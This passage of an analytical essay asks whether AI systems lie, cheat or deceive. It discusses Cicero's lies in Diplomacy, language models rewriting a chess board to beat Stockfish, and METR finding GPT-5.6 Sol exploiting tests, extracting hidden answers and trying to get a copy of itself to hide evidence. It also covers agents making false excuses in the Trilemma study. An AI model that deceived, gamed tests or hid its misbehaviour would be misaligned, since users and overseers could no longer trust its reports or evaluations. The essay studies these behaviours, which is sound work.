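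Suppose a program promises to support an ally in 20 turns, planning to do so each time, but then changes its plan and withholds support in 12. By the makers' standard, all 20 promises were honest. But an ally who trusted them was wrong 12 times, and if the program regularly benefits from this, Park and colleagues have grounds to call it deceptive. In ordinary English, we would probably call a person with this record unreliable. We would call him a liar only if he knew his record and kept promising as if he could be trusted.

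In Park and colleagues' best example, Cicero, playing as France, agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend those waters, and told Germany that England believed the promise. A change of plan can't easily explain this, because the agreement with Germany came first. If Cicero was still planning to join the attack when it reassured England, it was dishonest by its makers' own standard. Checking this requires a record of its plans as well as its messages, since the component that writes messages may have failed to follow the plan.

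In another example, Cicero said something plainly false, but the case for calling it deceit is weaker. After a technical fault took Cicero offline for a few minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Cicero learned to write from the messages of human players, who give excuses of this kind, so the reply may not have served any plan.

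When an experimenter tells people a story in which a robot means to deceive, they readily agree that it lied, but whether Cicero meant to deceive is disputed. Even if it did lie to England, it may have done nothing wrong, because people who play Diplomacy expect lies. Its makers' claim of honesty matters more outside the game, where people might trust a similar program not to mislead them.

### Cheating at chess

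Accusing a program of cheating is a stronger claim than saying it bluffed or lied, because a cheat breaks rules that the other players rely on. In poker, players cheat if they secretly cooperate against someone at the same table. In another test, Brown and Sandholm had one professional play against five copies of Pluribus. They explained that the copies "could not intentionally collude" because none had information about its opponents' identities or adapted to them. Readers had good reason to wonder about collusion, so the denial was informative, unlike a statement that a chessboard did not cheat.

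In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that language models had cheated at chess. It set them to play Stockfish, a much stronger player, and some of them tried to win by changing the record of the position. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of this kind of research, reports that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 8 per cent. The models were especially likely to do this if told that they could not win by normal play.

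Palisade also counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, arguing that a system making them deliberately "may be trying to confuse the engine". Summerfield and colleagues object that such a move may just be a bad one. They are right, and even a deliberately confusing move is not cheating if it is legal. Human players make such moves too. But Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often tried to hack the game, because it tried to rewrite the board so often.

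If a tennis player calls a serve out when it was in, he may have made a mistake, so we need to know whether there is a pattern. Suppose he makes 20 wrong calls and 18 of them favour him. If each error were equally likely to help either player, the chance of at least 18 favouring him would be about 1 in 5,000. This is strong evidence of bias, but he may still believe every call, because people often see what they hope to see. To call him a cheat, we also need evidence that he knew some of the serves were in.

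Whether "cheated" is a good description of what a language model did depends partly on what it was asked to do. If its only instruction is to win, it may change the board because it has misunderstood the task. An experimenter could tell it plainly to use only legal moves, and also give it chances to change the board in ways that wouldn't help it. If it still changed the board, but only to its own advantage, "cheated" would be a much better description.

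Palisade's study is compatible with Dennett's claim that cheating was unthinkable to Deep Blue, because Deep Blue considered only legal moves. A language model that can run commands on the computer holding the game can do more than choose a legal move. Whether cheating is unthinkable to a program therefore depends on how the program works, not on the fact that it is playing chess.

Dennett's reason for excusing Deep Blue from blame is also harder to apply to a language model. Deep Blue took in only chess moves, so it couldn't be given a moral reason, but a language model can be given the reason for a rule and can discuss it sensibly. The model still may not understand the reason or be able to act on it, but anyone who excuses it on those grounds has to argue that this is so.

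### How to score a cheat

Researchers who test AI systems have to decide what to do with results that a system obtained by cheating. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, faced this problem in June 2026 when it was estimating the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

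METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as expected. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer.

A chess match raises the same problem on a small scale. Suppose that a player wins three games fairly, wins four by cheating and loses three. An organiser who counts the four dishonest wins as losses gives him 3 points out of 10. If she declares those games void, he has 3 out of 6, and if she lets the results stand, he has 7 out of 10. METR's estimates differ much more:

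| Treatment of cheating | Chess player's score | GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 70% | over 270 hours | none given |

The organiser cannot work out from any of the chess scores how many games the player would have won by playing fairly throughout, because the player might have won some of the four games anyway. METR has the same difficulty, and leaving out the cheating also left it without data for several of its longest and most informative tasks. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but it does not regard any of the three figures as robust.

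METR also gives "cheating" a technical meaning, which works well for this purpose. If we replace "cheating attempt" with "invalid attempt", the figures stay the same. The definition covers a system that exploits a bug even if no one told it not to, and METR notes that the wording of a task may affect how often cheating occurs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* uses the word without METR's definition and adds that the model "tried to cover its tracks". Many readers will take this as a judgment of the model's character.

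Some evidence supports a reading closer to the ordinary one. METR says the model also tended to conceal misbehaviour, and that OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Concealment suggests that a system can distinguish between what it has done and what other people should find out, although, as with Ashley's dog, the system may only have learned which behaviour is rewarded. Outsiders can't examine these incidents. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

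### Whether to call it deception

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think many researchers use such words too freely. They compare work on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and her trainers took signs like this as evidence that she could combine words. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

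They accept that researchers may use psychological words, but ask for evidence that each one fits. In their view, a system deceives somebody only if it misleads them with false information "whilst privately maintaining an accurate representation of the true state of affairs". A chess program that reports the wrong position because its own record is wrong has not deceived anyone. Cicero's message to England would meet this condition if Cicero's plan still included the attack when it sent the message.

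In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) defend a looser use of the word. They had language models act for employees of an imaginary company. Two employees, Alice and Carol, privately refused to work with their colleague Bob because he had harassed them, but one of them had to. Their agents had instructions to keep private matters confidential but no instructions to deceive, and other agents kept asking them for reasons. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for a different task. Another 66 said nothing specifically false but presented a minor consideration as their real reason.

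Following Park and colleagues, Taraz and colleagues call this deception because the agents systematically tried to cause false beliefs. They answer critics such as Summerfield by saying that human-like words help with prediction. Someone who watches the first half of a run and concludes that an agent is trying to keep Alice away from Bob can predict the second half far better than someone who ascribes no goal to the agent. Taraz and colleagues use these words with "no claim about the mental states they would denote in a human". Dennett said something very similar about chess computers in 1971.

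Successful prediction is a good reason to say that the agents were trying to avoid Bob, but a weaker reason to say that they deceived people, because an agent that believed its false claims might send the same messages. But Taraz and colleagues report that all 41 agents that made false claims had already read the facts that contradicted them, and 20 had acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false. Summerfield and colleagues warn that such reasoning may reflect only part of how a model reaches its answer.

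Even if we take the reasoning at face value, it does not settle every case. Of the 20 agents that acknowledged a falsehood, 18 then argued their doubts away, and 12 of those came to treat the claim as true, so it is unclear whether those 12 still had an accurate private representation when they sent their messages. The same difficulty arises with people who talk themselves into a convenient belief, and we don't always call them liars.

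Another experiment provides evidence that doesn't depend on written reasoning. Alice's agent could accept an afternoon appointment with another colleague and then use it as an excuse to miss a meeting with Bob. GPT-5.6 Sol presented the appointment as fixed in 8 of 10 runs. When Alice had no reason to avoid Bob, the agents usually asked to move the appointment. Summerfield and colleagues ask for comparisons of this kind, and this one suggests that the agents treated the appointment as fixed only when that was useful. The evidence comes from a single imaginary office, and Taraz and colleagues don't claim that the same rates would occur elsewhere.

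Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) made an earlier attempt to keep the ordinary words without applying them literally to the system. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, they describe a chatbot as playing a character. In their view, it has no beliefs or intentions of its own, so it cannot literally deceive anyone, but it can play a deceptive character.

They also suggest distinguishing kinds of falsehood by asking the same question many times. A system that is making things up will give widely varying answers, while one that has learned something false will keep giving much the same wrong answer. A system playing a deceiver may also be consistent with one person, but it will have to tell different people different things. For example, a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer will lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who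 knows only the age. A tester who plays both buyers can detect the lies. Repeated questioning could also help explain Cicero's claim about a girlfriend. If the program gave a different excuse each time somebody asked where it had been, it was probably making things up.

Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account mainly concerns language models that have not had the additional training companies use to shape their behaviour, and they say it is unclear how well it fits models that have. The models in the recent studies of cheating and deception have had a great deal of this training. Role-play also describes Pluribus poorly, because it was not playing the part of a bluffer when it won money with weak hands.

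Unlike an actor who plays a swindler on stage, a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real harm while playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge this, and admit that the difference between playing a part and acting for oneself then starts to look "a little moot". A buyer who has overpaid for a car can truthfully say that the chatbot misled him, whether or not it intended to.
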